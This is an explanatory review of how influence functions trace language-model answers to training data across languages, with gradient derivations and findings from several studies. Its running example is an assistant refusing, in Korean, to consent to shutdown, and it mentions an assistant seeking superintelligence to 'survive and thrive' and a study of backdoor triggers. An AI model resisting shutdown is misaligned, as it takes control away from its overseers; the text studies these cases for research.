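# Shared Concept Representations Across Languages and the Influence of Training Data Between Them

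## What is cross-lingual influence, and what could explain it?

Cross-lingual influence is the effect that a training text in one language has on a language model's answers in another. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) notes that English dominates this collection for most large models. People can still write to such a model in Korean and get a sensible Korean reply. When researchers try to trace that reply to the training documents that influenced it, some of the documents they find are in English.

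Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, in Korean, that an experiment is over and that the assistant must consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, also in Korean. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated that, in their larger models, the English training passages that most increased the likelihood of this refusal in English also increased its likelihood in Korean. One of these passages is a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The scene contains no Korean, and the Korean exchange contains no English except the speaker labels "Human" and "Assistant". The two texts seem to have a theme in common. The model may have learned that theme independently of any language, but there are other possible explanations.

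### Tokens, layers and gradients

A tokenizer prepares text for a model by splitting it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries and is shared by all the model's languages. During training, the model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the higher its loss. The gradient measures how the loss on an example would change with a small change to each of the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training uses the gradient to change the parameters so that the loss falls. This process rewards a model for treating "cat" and the French "chat" as the same thing only to the extent that doing so helps it predict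 text.

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for every language, so an update that improves its prediction of an English document can also very slightly change its predictions in Korean. Influence is an estimate of how much the probability of a query (a prompt and the completion being studied) would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Researchers calculate this estimate from gradients because measuring the change directly would require a new training run for each document.

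The estimate is a single number that doesn't show why a document scores highly on a query. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the score may be high because the two texts share some other feature that tends to occur alongside the property of interest. A high score for the Hal scene could reflect a shared theme of survival or some more mundane similarity.

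To tell these apart, researchers look inside the model. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, using information from earlier tokens, and after the last layer the model converts the result into next-token probabilities. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which each respond to one interpretable property of the text. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a unit trained to find such a direction. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe features that range from particular words and phrases to sentiments and steps of reasoning.

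### Where languages meet in the training data

Some web documents contain more than one language. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted such documents into three types, using a corpus that paired English with German, Spanish or French. Parallel documents contain a text and its translation, such as an advertisement for a Toronto loft in French and then in English. Code-switched documents use two languages without translating between them, as when an English account of a festival quotes the crowd's chant in the local language. The rest combine unrelated passages, such as an English passage about forest fires followed by a French notice about Flash Player. Mixed-language documents made up about 2 per cent of the corpus, and roughly one in seven of them was parallel.

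Languages can also share vocabulary when every document is in a single language. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways this happens between English and Spanish. Some shared tokens mean the same in both, such as the name "Batman" or the cognate "actor". Others match only in spelling, like "pie", which is Spanish for "foot". Languages with different scripts share fewer words, though numerals and names in Latin letters still recur. For Chinese and Arabic, the tokens that share a meaning with English are often English words that writers use within their own language, so shared vocabulary and code-switching overlap.

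### Three explanations

According to the abstraction explanation, influence crosses languages because the model computes with meanings that do not depend on the language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a shared abstract space where meanings exist and some processing happens before the result is expressed in a particular language. If so, a model could learn something in one language and apply it in another. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a more formal version, in which early layers map the input into a space of meanings, middle layers compute there, and late layers turn the result back into words. It also considers an alternative, in which the model divides its activation space into separate regions, one for each language, and computes in each one separately.

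The translation-alignment explanation is that the model learns to match equivalent expressions from documents that contain the same text in two languages. After reading the French half of the loft advertisement, for example, a model can predict the English half far better if the French for "ceilings" makes the English word more likely. Training on many such documents would teach the model these matches, and an update on an English text would then also affect the matching French expressions. The model would need to learn many correspondences for this, but it would not need anything that deserves to be called a concept.

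The surface explanation is that the two texts share tokens, such as a name or a date, and the update makes those tokens more likely wherever they occur. Alternatively, the supposedly foreign document contains a stray passage in the language of the query.

An example from Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, shows how hard it can be to choose between explanations. They trained a multilingual model to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. One Spanish test pair listed the societies a man named Winarsky belongs to in two different orders. Two of the training examples that most influenced the model's correct answer were also reordered lists, a German pair about the languages someone speaks and a French pair about a festival's sponsors. The model may have learned that the order of a list does not affect its meaning, or it may have been responding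 to strings of proper names separated by commas. The training set also contained translations of the same items in five languages, which gave the model an opportunity to match them up.

These explanations are compatible. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) approximates one example's effect on another prediction as the sum of two terms. The first is large when both examples push the same output tokens up or down. The second lets different tokens affect each other through the model's internal activations and the shared output layer that turns activations into token probabilities. A single influence score can therefore contain a surface part and a deeper part. The first term also grows when the two contexts have similar activations, so the two terms do not cleanly separate these parts.

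Abstraction and translation alignment can both be true, because abstraction is a claim about what the trained model computes, while translation alignment is a claim about what in the data made the languages match. Translated text might be what leads a model to form a shared concept. The two explanations conflict only when the model learns correspondences between languages but still uses separate machinery for each, or when it forms shared concepts without any translations to learn from.

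### A working definition of abstraction

To make "abstract" precise enough to test, we say that a model uses an abstract concept if one internal variable serves the same computation in every language, and changing that variable changes the outcome in all of them.

Lindsey and colleagues divide the task of finding the opposite of "small" into an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and an output language, and treat each as something a researcher could replace separately. For example, a researcher could take the internal features for "hot" from an English prompt and substitute them for those for "small" while the model processes a French prompt. If the operand is abstract, the model should then complete the French sentence with the French word for "cold", and the same replacement in a Chinese sentence should produce the Chinese word.

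The second half of the definition, about changing the outcome, is needed because resemblance is weak evidence. Wu and colleagues check whether a sentence's activation is closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence in the same foreign language. A model could pass this check without using the resemblance to produce its answer, so they also edit the shared space to see whether the output changes.

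Dumas and colleagues describe two possibilities that can be tested by editing activations. If concept and language are independent, an activation might split into two parts, *z* = *z*(concept) + *z*(language), which lie at right angles, so that either can change without affecting the other. If they are entangled, no such split exists, and the model translates by mapping the French version of a concept to its Chinese version with a rule specific to that pair of languages. To test this, they average the activations for one concept over several languages and insert the average into a new prompt by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. The average is still a usable concept if concept and language are independent, but it should be an incoherent mixture if they are entangled.

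A failed patch is harder to interpret than a successful one. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) gives two conditions for this kind of patch to work: the concept's representation must not depend on the language, and the output language must be aligned with the space that contains that representation. A model might meet the first condition and still fail to produce the word in Swahili, for example, because it can't reliably turn the concept into Swahili words.

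The definition doesn't specify where the variable comes from, so a concept the model built from translated text qualifies. A concept whose activation lies closest to English words also qualifies, provided it has the same function in the other languages. Abstraction in this sense is also a matter of degree. A model may have it for antonyms but not for the capital of Peru, or for French and Chinese but not for Swahili.

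### What each explanation predicts

Four kinds of experiment can distinguish between the explanations. Most test more directly, without influence scores, whether something a model learned in one language shows up in another, which researchers call transfer. In the table, translation alignment means the version in which the model learns only correspondences. If translations taught the model a real shared concept, the predictions for the last two rows are the same as those for abstraction.

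| Experiment | Abstraction | Translation alignment | Surface overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove translations from training | Transfer survives | Transfer falls, and returns when the translations do | Little change while names and numerals remain |
| Give the languages no shared tokens | Transfer survives | Transfer survives only if the data still contain translations | Transfer disappears |
| Edit an internal concept | The answer changes to match in every language | The answer changes only in languages with a learned match to the edited form | No systematic change in other languages |
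| Teach a fact in one language only | The model can state it in the others | The model can state it where the key words have learned counterparts | The model can state it where the key words look the same |

Testing the effect of removing translations requires training a model from scratch, since a finished model has already learned from any translations in its training data. Shao and colleagues prepare four versions of each bilingual corpus: the original, one without any mixed-language documents, one that restores only the parallel documents, and one that restores only the code-switching. Comparing the last two shows whether translation itself matters or just the presence of two languages in one document. The removal cannot be quite complete, because their filter first flags documents by how evenly the two languages are mixed, and the threshold they chose would probably miss a document with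 only one or two per cent of its text in the second language. So even if cross-lingual influence came entirely from translations, a prediction that it would disappear after filtering would be too strong.

Researchers can remove shared tokens without changing the text by renumbering the vocabulary. Kallini and colleagues give the second language its own copy of each token, so that "actor" in Spanish and "actor" in English are unrelated symbols to the model. They also train versions that share only tokens with similar meanings, or only tokens with dissimilar meanings, to separate the effect of a shared meaning from that of a shared symbol. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses English as both languages. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the first copy keeps the numbers 0 to *V* − 1 and the second gets *V* to 2*V* −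 1. The copies have identical grammar, word order and subject matter, and no document mixes them. Surface overlap and translation alignment both predict no transfer between the copies, while abstraction predicts that transfer will occur. A failure would mean that common structure was not enough for training to find the shared variable, but models of real languages could still have one, because their training data also contains shared names and translations.

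Editing a concept is the most direct test of the definition because it changes the variable itself. But an edit to a finished model can succeed whether the concept developed from translations or without them, so finding out which happened requires experiments that change the training data.

Teaching a fact in one language requires a fact that the model cannot have met elsewhere. Gaber and colleagues invent 2,048 of them, for instance that "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", and mix paraphrases into the training text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fit a line to the model's accuracy on questions in language A:

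accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

The score is 100 × β_B / β_A. A score of 100 means that reading the fact in the foreign language helps as much as reading it in the language of the question, and a score of 0 means that it does not help. Dividing by β_A prevents a model from scoring higher just because it learns facts better in general. Full abstraction, in which the model shares its representations of the company, the bicycles and the link between them across languages, predicts a score near 100. A low score has more than one possible explanation. For example, a model might have a shared concept of bicycles but still store the link to Cultramive under the tokens of the language in which it read about the company.

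## How is influence calculated, and why would shared representations carry it between languages?

An influence score compares the gradient from a training example with the gradient from the query. The score is high when an update that helps the model predict the example would also help it predict the query. Both gradients depend on the model's activations. If an English document and a Korean query produce similar activations, training on the document can change the model's answer to the query even when they share no words.

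### The influence function

The influence function comes from statistics, where it dates from the 1970s and measures how much a single observation affects a fitted model. Suppose that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss, and that one training example *z* then gets a small amount of extra weight, ε. The lowest point moves slightly, and the parameters move with it by approximately

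Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. Multiplying the movement by the query's own gradient, g(q), gives the change in the query's loss. Reversing the sign of that change gives the gain in the query's log-probability, which per unit of extra weight is

influence of *z* on *q* = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

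This formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient is the push that the example gives to each parameter. The inverse curvature matrix converts that push into a movement. Parameters move little where the average loss curves steeply, because moving them far would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. If an example pushes equally hard on two parameters whose curvatures are 100 and 1, the second moves a hundred times as far. The query gradient then picks out the part of the movement that affects the query.

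On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the training sequence would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose scores they plotted, no sequence scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1. The model seems to have learned these answers from many documents, each with a small effect.

Neural networks break the assumptions behind the formula. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and the Hessian may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which treats the network as linear around its current parameters and never has negative curvature. They also add damping, a small constant λ, to the curvature in every direction:

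influence of *z* on *q* ≈ g(q)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g(z)

With these changes, the score estimates how the finished model would adjust to the extra example while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. It no longer estimates what a full retraining would do, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations of a model's representations during training.

Because of this limitation, a list of influential documents with no translations in it is only weak evidence that translations played no part in aligning the languages. If translated documents aligned English with Korean early in training, their influence on a Korean query might now be small because the alignment already exists. Documents like the Hal scene, which affect the query through that alignment, would get the high scores instead.

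### EK-FAC, TracIn and TrackStar

The matrix G has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a full 52-billion-parameter model it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) instead treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two small matrices, A and S. A describes how the layer's input activations vary across the training data, and S describes how the error signals passed back to the layer during training vary. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 10¹² entries, while A and S have a million each.

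The split assumes that activations and error signals vary independently. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version that Grosse and colleagues use, partly corrects the error this introduces. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and remeasures the curvature along each one, which requires another pass over the data.

Calculating influence requires a gradient for every candidate document, and computing these for a whole training corpus would take about as much computation as the original training. One shortcut is to keep only the 10,000 sequences whose distinctive words best match the query's. For a Korean query, that filter would discard almost every English document before scoring. Grosse and colleagues also used a second method, which compresses the query gradients so that one pass over unfiltered data can serve many queries. They scanned at least 10 million sequences this way.

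TracIn avoids the curvature matrix. A single training step on *z* moves the parameters by −η g(z), where η is the learning rate, and so lowers the query's loss by about η g(q)·g(z). TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

TracIn(*z*, *q*) = Σ η g(q)·g(z), with both gradients recomputed at each checkpoint

Choenni and colleagues used a version of TracIn without the learning rates, with one checkpoint per pass through the data. TracIn uses checkpoints from several stages of training, so it can detect an effect that has faded by the end, but only if someone saved a checkpoint while the effect was present.

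When influence is calculated as a plain product of gradients, examples with very large gradients score highly on almost everything. Choenni and colleagues noticed that Korean examples ranked top suspiciously often when they tried an unnormalised influence method. They switched to cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. Without a correction like this, a study could mistake a language with large gradients for one with wide influence.

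*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method for large models that includes this correction. TrackStar divides each component of a gradient by its typical size and compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection. It then applies an approximate curvature correction that gives less weight to whatever the queries have in common, such as a question template. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1. The compressed gradients can be stored once and reused for any query, although those for 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

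The sign convention differs between papers. In the formulas above, as in Grosse and colleagues, a positive score means that the training example makes the query more likely. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) puts a minus sign in front of the same product, so helpful examples have negative scores. Choenni and colleagues write the influence function with a minus sign and TracIn without one, while *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) writes TracIn with a minus sign.

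### From gradients to representations

Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply an incoming activation *a* by a weight matrix *W* to produce an output *Wa*. During training, the network passes back to each layer an error signal *d*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The loss falls if the output moves in the opposite direction to *d*. The gradient for the weight that connects input *j* to output *i* is the error at the output times the activation at the input, *dᵢaⱼ*. For one token, the layer's whole gradient is the outer product of *d* and *a*, which is the matrix of all these products.

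Now take a second token, from another text, with activation *a′* and error signal *d′*. The inner product of the two gradients multiplies matching entries and adds them up:

Σᵢⱼ (*dᵢaⱼ*)(*d′ᵢa′ⱼ*) = (*a*·*a′*)(*d*·*d′*)

The first factor measures how similar the layer's inputs are in the two contexts. The second measures whether the same change in the layer's output would improve both predictions. Since the factors are multiplied, either one can reduce the result to zero. For whole documents, the score is the sum of these products over every layer and every pair of tokens, so a few tokens can account for most of it.

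K-FAC keeps this form and reweights each factor:

(*a*ᵀA⁻¹*a′*)(*d*ᵀS⁻¹*d′*)

Directions in which activations are large for most of the training data now count for less, and rare directions count for more. The same is true of error signals.

EK-FAC and damping make the factorisation approximate. In coordinates along K-FAC's directions, the EK-FAC score for one pair of tokens is Σᵢⱼ (*aⱼa′ⱼ*)(*dᵢd′ᵢ*)/(Λᵢⱼ + λ), where Λᵢⱼ is the measured curvature for that pair of directions and λ is the damping. The sum would separate into two factors if λ were zero and every Λᵢⱼ were the product of one number for *i* and another for *j*, but neither is true in practice. The score is still zero, whatever the curvature, if the two activations have no nonzero coordinates in common in this basis.

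### A worked example

Suppose a model trains on the English sentence "Ice is cold", and the query is its Korean equivalent, "eoreumeun chagapda". In both sentences, the model has to predict the last word. Suppose also that a middle layer has only three coordinates, one each for the concept of coldness, English and Korean. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Activation (concept, English, Korean) | Error signal (concept, English, Korean) |
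|---|---|---|
| English training sentence | (3, 1, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |
| Korean query | (3, 0, 1) | (−2, 0, −1) |

The inner product of the activations is 3 × 3 = 9, and that of the error signals is (−2) × (−2) = 4, so the gradient product is 9 × 4 = 36. If the query had been the English sentence itself, the gradient product would have been 10 × 5 = 50. The English sentence therefore has 72 per cent as much effect on the Korean query as it would have on an identical English query, although the two sentences share no words.

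The error signals match because strengthening the concept coordinate would make both correct words more likely. This requires the later layers to turn the same coordinate into "cold" after an English sentence and into "chagapda" after a Korean one. If they used a separate coordinate for each language, with error signals such as (0, −2, 0) and (0, 0, −2), the product would be zero despite the similar activations. It would also be zero if the model represented the two languages in separate coordinates, with activations such as (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3).

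K-FAC reweighting gives more weight to specific similarities than to features that all text has. Without it, the overlap between the two activations is 9 and the overlap of the English activation with itself is 10, a ratio of 0.9. Suppose the language coordinates have an average squared value of 1 across the training data. If the "concept" coordinate has an average squared value of 9, because it is active in nearly all text, reweighting lowers the ratio to 0.5. If that value is only 0.1, because the coordinate is active mainly in text about cold things, reweighting raises the ratio to 0.99.

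In the output layer, the coordinates of the error signal are the entries of the vocabulary. The error for each word is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if it was the correct word. Let the vocabulary be "cold", "hot", "chagapda" and "tteugeopda" (Korean for "hot"). If the model gives 0.59 to the correct word, 0.39 to its opposite and 0.01 to each word of the other language, the error signals are:

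English: (−0.41, 0.39, 0.01, 0.01)

Korean: (0.01, 0.01, −0.41, 0.39)

Their inner product is −0.0004, compared with 0.32 for the English signal with itself. Even if the activations overlap as much as they did in the middle layer, almost no influence passes through this layer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) multiplies error overlap by activation overlap in the same way to estimate, with little compute, how training on one token affects another. The near-zero inner product fits *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023), which finds that last-layer gradients for examples with different labels become nearly perpendicular as a classifier grows more confident.

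If the correct answer were "1945" in both languages, the error signals in the output layer would match, and the surface explanation would be enough to explain the influence. The choice of layers therefore partly determines what a study can find. Yeh and colleagues calculate influence from the word-embedding layer, which stores one vector per vocabulary entry. A text produces a gradient only for the entries that occur in it, so the score is a sum over shared words. An English document and a Korean query in different scripts could therefore affect each other only through shared tokens such as names, numerals or the markers at the start and end of a text. Yeh and colleagues found that the start and end markers let the method connect related English texts with few words in common, because the gradient at the first layer has passed through all the layers above.

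Grosse and colleagues calculate influence using only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. They leave out the word embeddings and the output layer, so the Korean score for the Hal scene can't come from a direct match in either. However, the highest perceptrons still receive error signals that depend closely on the exact words.

### Why overlap does not identify its cause

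The abstraction and translation-alignment explanations both predict the numbers in the middle layer. A model with one internal variable for coldness would have a large first coordinate in both languages, and so would a model that learned from bilingual web pages to give "cold" and "chagapda" similar vectors. The gradient product is 36 either way. Influence passing through the middle layers therefore counts against the surface explanation but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

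*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes similarity, where the same sentences are neighbours in each language, from alignment, where the languages also use the same coordinates. Influence between languages requires alignment, not just similarity. Suppose the model swapped the concept and Korean coordinates for every Korean sentence. Distances among Korean sentences would stay the same, but the query's activation would become (1, 0, 3), and its overlap with the English activation would fall from 9 to 3.

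Doshi and colleagues study artificial languages whose grammars share abstract rules but differ in their surface rules. In their theory, common structure produces similarity, and alignment appears once there is enough code-switched text. If this is also true of natural languages, strong cross-lingual influence would be at least as much evidence of mixed-language training data as of abstraction. However, the languages in the theory are much simpler than English and Korean, and a shared coordinate caused by code-switching could still meet the definition of an abstract concept.

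### How reliable are the scores?

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the quantity it approximates, which is how a finished model changes when it is adjusted but kept close to its current state. On small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC's estimates correlated with this quantity about as well as those of a much slower standard method, and better than plain gradient products. This is evidence that they calculated the intended quantity accurately, but it doesn't show whether that quantity identifies the documents that taught the model its behaviour.

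In 2024, Li and colleagues tested whether influence methods could find training examples of the same kind as a test case, with discouraging results. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and compared three gradient methods with a simple alternative that ranks examples by the similarity of their internal representations.

One task mixed harmful instructions with harmless ones, and each method had to identify which examples had caused a harmful answer. When half the examples were harmful, the gradient methods ranked a harmful one first at least 92 per cent of the time for Llama 2. When only 8 per cent were harmful, they did so between 0.1 and 7.3 per cent of the time, which is no better than picking at random. Representation similarity stayed above 97 per cent throughout. For sentences labelled with five emotions, the gradient methods matched the right emotion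 for Llama 2 between 27 and 33 per cent of the time, compared with 88.5 per cent for representation similarity. For ten types of arithmetic problem, every method scored at least 94 per cent on both models. With five different backdoor triggers (phrases that switch on harmful behaviour), the gradient methods found a matching trigger at most 43 per cent of the time for Llama 2, while representation similarity always found one.

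They suggest three causes. Damping can outweigh the curvature matrix, so the correction has almost no effect. It is also hard to tell whether fine-tuning has converged. Finally, a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by 0.24 percentage points after the harmless fine-tuning and by about 91 after the harmful fine-tuning.

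The third argument is weaker than it looks, because the influence formula multiplies the parameter change by the query gradient and so depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Unnormalised gradients may also contribute to the poor accuracy, since Li and colleagues define the score as a plain product. They did not test EK-FAC or trace influence back to pretraining, so their results apply only indirectly to the Korean shutdown query.

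Their test also assumes that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the query, which Chang and colleagues showed can be wrong. They traced factual answers from an 8-billion-parameter model to a pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens, and compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. BM25 put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 85 per cent of queries, compared with 52 per cent for TrackStar. But when they trained the model for one further step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.83. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, those retrieved by TrackStar had more effect than sentences known to state the fact.

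The comparison is somewhat biased toward TrackStar, because a product of gradients roughly predicts the effect of one more training step. It still shows that a document can influence a model without containing the answer. Evaluations of this kind often conflict. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

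### A test with controlled training data

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a more direct test in 2026. They chose a property of English, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, and removed every training sentence they could find that contained it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, then kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences had evidently made the difference on those items, so a good influence method should rank those sentences highly.

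The models were similar to GPT-2, an early language model, and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each item, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on a wrong version ("The boy hurt herself") from its influence on the right one ("The boy hurt himself"). They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the property. The table gives the best result among three methods for the largest models.

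| Property | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?"), and words like "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC worked best for grammar and TrackStar for facts. Gradient similarity without a curvature correction was always the weakest. BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly because it only had to match the word, but it did worse than the best influence method on most other properties.

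Many of the apparent errors were reasonable. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it can still teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine forms. The results for facts were harder to interpret. For the Wikipedia model and K-FAC, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Scaling the gradients to equal length caused another problem, because it gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. About 22 per cent of the top sentences had no main verb, and most of these were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

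Influence rankings also depend on how the gradients are compressed. Using only 16 queries per property, Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC with compressed query gradients, as in Grosse and colleagues, to versions that also compress the training gradients. The rankings agreed only loosely, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.75, but the share of correct sentences in the top ten was never more than 6 points below that of the best version.

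These results suggest basing cross-lingual claims on averages over many queries and being cautious about any single document. If an English passage about Paris scores highly on a Korean question about the capital of France, the model may have learned the fact from it, or the passage may just have made the name "Paris" more likely. Subtracting the influence on a wrong answer, such as the Korean for "Lyon", would remove some effects unrelated to the fact, like a shared topic or question format, but not a general preference for "Paris".

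The same applies to the shutdown query. Grosse and colleagues ranked passages by their effect on the refusal alone. The Hal scene could have scored highly because it makes the model more likely to refuse, or because it makes the model more likely to produce any conversation with a computer. Comparing the refusal with a Korean reply in which the assistant consents would help distinguish these explanations. Sindlinger and colleagues found such a contrast essential for reflexive pronouns and for words like "anymore".

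A stronger check is to retrain the model without the most influential examples. Choenni and colleagues did this with their multilingual paraphrase model, removing the top 50 to 250 examples. The model's confidence in the correct answers fell, and the drop levelled off after about 100 examples. The removed examples came from the query's own language as well as from others, so the result supports the ranking as a whole more than its cross-lingual part. Removing only the examples in other languages would test that part more directly. Sindlinger and colleagues trained on English alone, so their design doesn't test how well the methods recover evidence across languages. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain their models without the highest-scoring passages because it would have required too much computation.

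## What have influence studies found across languages?

Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies published in 2023. Grosse and colleagues measured how English pretraining passages affect answers in Korean and Turkish, and Choenni and colleagues measured how fine-tuning examples in several languages affect one another. Both found influence between languages, but neither could observe how the languages became aligned. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) uses "influence" in the psycholinguistic sense. It examines how the grammar of a model's first language affects its second, and does not trace the effect to training documents.

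### English passages and translated queries

Grosse and colleagues used four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their two English queries were the shutdown refusal and "Water is composed of", completed with "hydrogen and oxygen". For each model and query, they took the ten most influential English training sequences. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish by hand and calculated the same sequences' influence on the translations.

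In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. The influence grew gradually with model size. The paper shows this as a grid of coloured cells, one for each sequence and language, shaded by score. It gives no average or ratio, so a reader can see the trend but can't tell whether a typical Korean score was half or a twentieth of the English one.

The comparison between models also changes both the model's size and the sequences being scored, because each model had its own ten sequences. For the shutdown query, the small model's top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the English refusal but had little else to do with it. One was a news report about an Israeli coalition that had lost its majority. A sequence that scores highly because of shared English words should have little influence on a Korean query. The largest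 model's top sequences were closer to the query's theme, and included the Hal scene and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. So larger models may have aligned Korean with English more closely, or they may have responded more to themes, which survive translation better than words do. Scoring the same set of sequences in all four models would help separate these possibilities.

The water query is more informative on this point. Grosse and colleagues found that for simple facts, even the smallest model's top sequences often stated the answer. If that was also true of water, English passages stating the fact influenced the small model's response to the English query but had almost none of that influence when the query was in Korean or Turkish. The Turkish words *hidrojen* and *oksijen* even resemble the English ones. This makes it more likely that alignment between the languages improved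 with model size.

This result comes from only two queries, and the way the researchers chose the sequences limits it further. They selected passages for their influence on the English queries and did not search for the documents with the most influence on the Korean or Turkish versions. A Korean story about a robot might matter far more to the Korean refusal than the Hal scene does. The selection could also make the drop from English to Korean look larger than it is, because some of the ten highest scores out of millions will be high partly by chance, and that chance need not carry over to the translations. The ten sequences are also a tiny part of what shaped the answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, even the top 1 per cent of scanned sequences accounted for only 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence.

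Given this result, it is reasonable to expect English documents to have some influence on larger models' answers in other languages. But the result doesn't show how fast that influence grows with model size or where it levels off, and four models from 2022 are a weak basis for extrapolating to the much larger ones that companies train now. It also doesn't show whether the influence grew because larger models form more abstract concepts or because they learn more word correspondences from translations. Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their findings applied to the assistant that had produced the refusal, which was larger than any of the four models and had been fine-tuned. Their scores describe how pretraining made such a refusal possible, but not why the assistant gave it.

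### Which layers carry the influence?

EK-FAC gives a separate score for each layer. In the 52-billion-parameter model, influence came about equally from the lower, middle and upper layers when averaged over 50 queries, with the top 500 sequences for each, but individual queries varied a lot. Famous quotations and simple facts, including the water query, drew mainly on the upper layers. Arithmetic, programming and translation from English to Mandarin drew mainly on the middle layers. Queries in which the assistant played a misaligned AI also drew mainly on the middle layers, and somewhat on the lower and upper layers.

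Grosse and colleagues then recalculated influence separately for the lower, middle and upper thirds of the layers. One query was "Inflation is often measured using", completed with "the Consumer Price Index". For the lower and upper layers, the top sequence contained the name of the index. For the middle layers, it was a list of economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence, that didn't mention the index. In another query, an assistant said it wanted to become superintelligent to "survive and thrive". The upper layers retrieved a management text containing that phrase, and the lower layers retrieved a piece about fake videos that used the word "superintelligent". The middle layers retrieved an essay arguing that a machine with any goal will try to keep itself running.

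These results suggest that influence most likely passes between languages through the middle layers, because thematic matches can survive translation, unlike matches of English words. But the queries were in English, and the researchers did not break down the Korean and Turkish scores by layer. In English, the water query's influence came mainly from the upper layers, which favoured shared tokens, yet in larger models some of it reached Korean and Turkish. Without the breakdown, it is unclear whether a smaller contribution from the middle layers explains this or the upper layers depend less on exact words than the English examples suggest.

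Documents containing translations clearly mattered for one query, in which the prompt was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog and the completion was the same paragraph in Mandarin. Most of the 100 most influential sequences consisted of English statements followed by their Mandarin translations. The researchers report that putting the Mandarin first reduced influence by at least a factor of ten, although in the example they print it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so the English after it had added little.

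The same thing happened within English. The researchers invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that mentioned the presidency before the name strongly influenced a query in the same order. Sentences that began with the name had much less influence, and deleting the presidency from them did not change it. Grosse and colleagues suggest that lower layers represent the preceding words while upper layers predict the next ones, using separate parameters.

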